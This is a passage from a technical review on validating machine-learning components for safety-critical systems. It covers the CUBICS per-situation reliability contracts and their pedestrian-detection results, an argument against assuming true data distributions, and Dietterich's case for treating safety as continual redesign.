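Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and the Technical University of Munich, use a few broad situations that people can name. *CUBICS* proposes a contract for each component, pairing assumptions about the situation, such as "foggy and near dawn or dusk", with a guarantee about performance in that situation. Field data then updates both. The component can run in shadow mode, in which engineers record its outputs but the vehicle does not act on them.

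For each situation, the method keeps a count of successes *r* and failures *s*. It expresses these as

- belief that the component will succeed, *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2),
- disbelief, *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and
- uncertainty, 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. If the situation is unclear, the method divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80 percent chance of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

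Herd and colleagues first ran 5,000 simulated cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the method recovered those rates. They then tested an image detector on BDD100K, a public collection of driving pictures. The following table shows the detector's recall, which is the share of people in the pictures it detected.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
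|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure does not show the poor result in fog. With only 22 people in fog, the ordinary 95 percent interval for recall runs from about 8 to 45 percent, and it could be wider if several of them appear in the same picture. Even so, the upper end is well below the recall on clear days. An engineer could exclude fog from the operational domain or collect more foggy pictures.

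There was one observation of a truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method gives an expected recall of 33 percent and an uncertainty of 0.67. This avoids treating one failure as proof that the detector always fails, but the 33 percent comes mostly from the starting assumption.

A small rate of labelling errors can distort results for rare situations. Suppose the system wrongly records 1 percent of the clear-day observations as fog at dawn or dusk. This adds about 42 people to the 22 already in that group and raises the expected recall in fog from 25 to about 51 percent. Herd and colleagues conclude from their tests that realistic labelling errors do not change which situations look riskier. That may be true, but a guarantee with a numerical limit could still be badly wrong.

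Like the committee's catalogue, CUBICS cannot account for situations that nobody listed. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million situations, most of which would have little or no data. The method gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. A company could look for such a decline by also running a sequential test in each situation, like those proposed for hospital models. CUBICS has not yet been shown to work on live field data or with several connected components.

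Dong and colleagues' cells are much finer, and an algorithm can create them without anyone naming each condition. But engineers can't write requirements for such cells, whereas they can put a scenario such as "fog at dawn" directly into a safety case. In both designs, the team can change the weights when the mix changes, without retesting the model.

### Whether there is a true distribution

Estimating those weights suggests that there is a true distribution to discover. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2026) deny this, at least for predictions about people, arguing that any such distribution depends on which population and period someone chooses.

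They trained pairs of models to predict income from US census data, one on data from 2017 alone and the other on data from 2014 to 2017. On 2018 data from the four largest states, the two versions were about equally accurate, but for the best-tuned models, about 10 percent of the predictions differed by at least 10 percent. There is no more reason to take the "true" probabilities from one period than from the other.

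They also imagine a lender with records of only three people who share an unusually favourable profile, two of whom defaulted. It would be odd to say that the true chance of default for such people is two-thirds, because one more record could change that estimate greatly. The lender wants a pattern that works well across many customers.

Höltgen and Williamson argue that learning theory works almost unchanged without assuming a distribution. This is their response to the defense that a distribution is a useful simplification even if it isn't real. For example, suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 100 patient records. Of all the ways to divide the records into two equal groups, about 97 percent give groups whose error rates are within 20 percentage points of each other. This follows from counting the divisions, without assuming that the patients came from a distribution. Their theorem extends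 the idea to models chosen to fit one of the groups.

But a hospital faces only one division, between the patients it has already treated and those it will treat later. That division is not random, and a pandemic can make the two groups very different. The theorem therefore does not solve the problem of changing inputs, but it makes the assumption easier to see. Höltgen and Williamson want developers to think concretely about how the training, validation and deployment populations relate.

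An error rate therefore has to refer to a specified set of cases. A test on 1,000 patients chosen at random from last year's 50,000 supports a confidence interval for the error rate among those 50,000, but not among next year's patients.

Engineering requirements need the same precision. "At most 0.5 percent error at night" is incomplete because it does not specify which encounters are counted. A requirement of "errors in at most 0.5 percent of this fleet's night encounters next winter" could later be checked against records. This argument does not apply to a proof that covers every input in a region, because such a proof uses no frequencies. Setting a limit for each scenario avoids assumptions about how often each scenario occurs, but testing the limit still requires a defined population of encounters within each scenario.

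Höltgen and Williamson limit their claim to social settings and accept that distributions are useful idealisations in stable settings such as gambling. Camera noise may be stable enough to treat this way, but the behaviour of patients and pedestrians may not be. In most cases, their argument changes how developers should justify a calculation more than it changes the result.

### Safety as continual redesign

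Because no catalogue is complete, Dietterich treats design as work that never ends. He draws on Leveson's view of safety as a control problem, in which engineers, managers, regulators, elected officials and others must keep a system safe despite disturbances. These disturbances include unfamiliar objects on the road, as well as budget cuts and staff reductions at the company responsible for the system.

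Handling something new to the system requires detecting it, working out what it is, collecting data, then retraining and revalidating the system. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, Dietterich says this takes "both automated and human organizational processes". Software might safely add a new hazard to a car's route planner or prepare training data, but some repairs will require people to redesign the whole system.

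Near misses can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Some are easy to record, such as hard braking or passing too close to an object. Others are harder to identify. Suppose a car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car's records show no violation, because the pedestrian moved in time. To count this as a near miss, the company needs a causal model of what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking.

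Dietterich argues that a company should be "poised to adapt", a phrase he borrows from David Woods, who studies resilient systems. The company should be ready to revisit earlier design decisions when conditions change. This means keeping the simulator, hazard analysis and scenario catalogue up to date, and retaining people who know how to use them.

The proposal could be expensive to follow. A company with 1,000 scenarios needs about 2 million clean verification pictures for a 0.5 percent limit in all of them, and it has to test every scenario again after retraining. It can easily rerun the old pictures, but once developers have used the failures to improve the model, those pictures no longer provide independent evidence. With four releases a year and fresh pictures each time, the company would need 8 million labelled pictures annually for verification alone, and far more to meet stricter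 targets.

Frequent redesign also conflicts with aviation's preference for frozen models and goes beyond the limited changes that medical regulators usually approve in advance. Dietterich (2025) points out in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that general-purpose AI has no defined operational domain outside narrow applications, so a team would not know where its catalogue should end.

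The work has to continue for as long as the product is in use. If a company closes the team that investigates novelties, its cars or medical devices may stay in use for years with an increasingly outdated catalogue. Regulators could require the company to fund the work for the product's service life, or to withdraw the product when the work stops.
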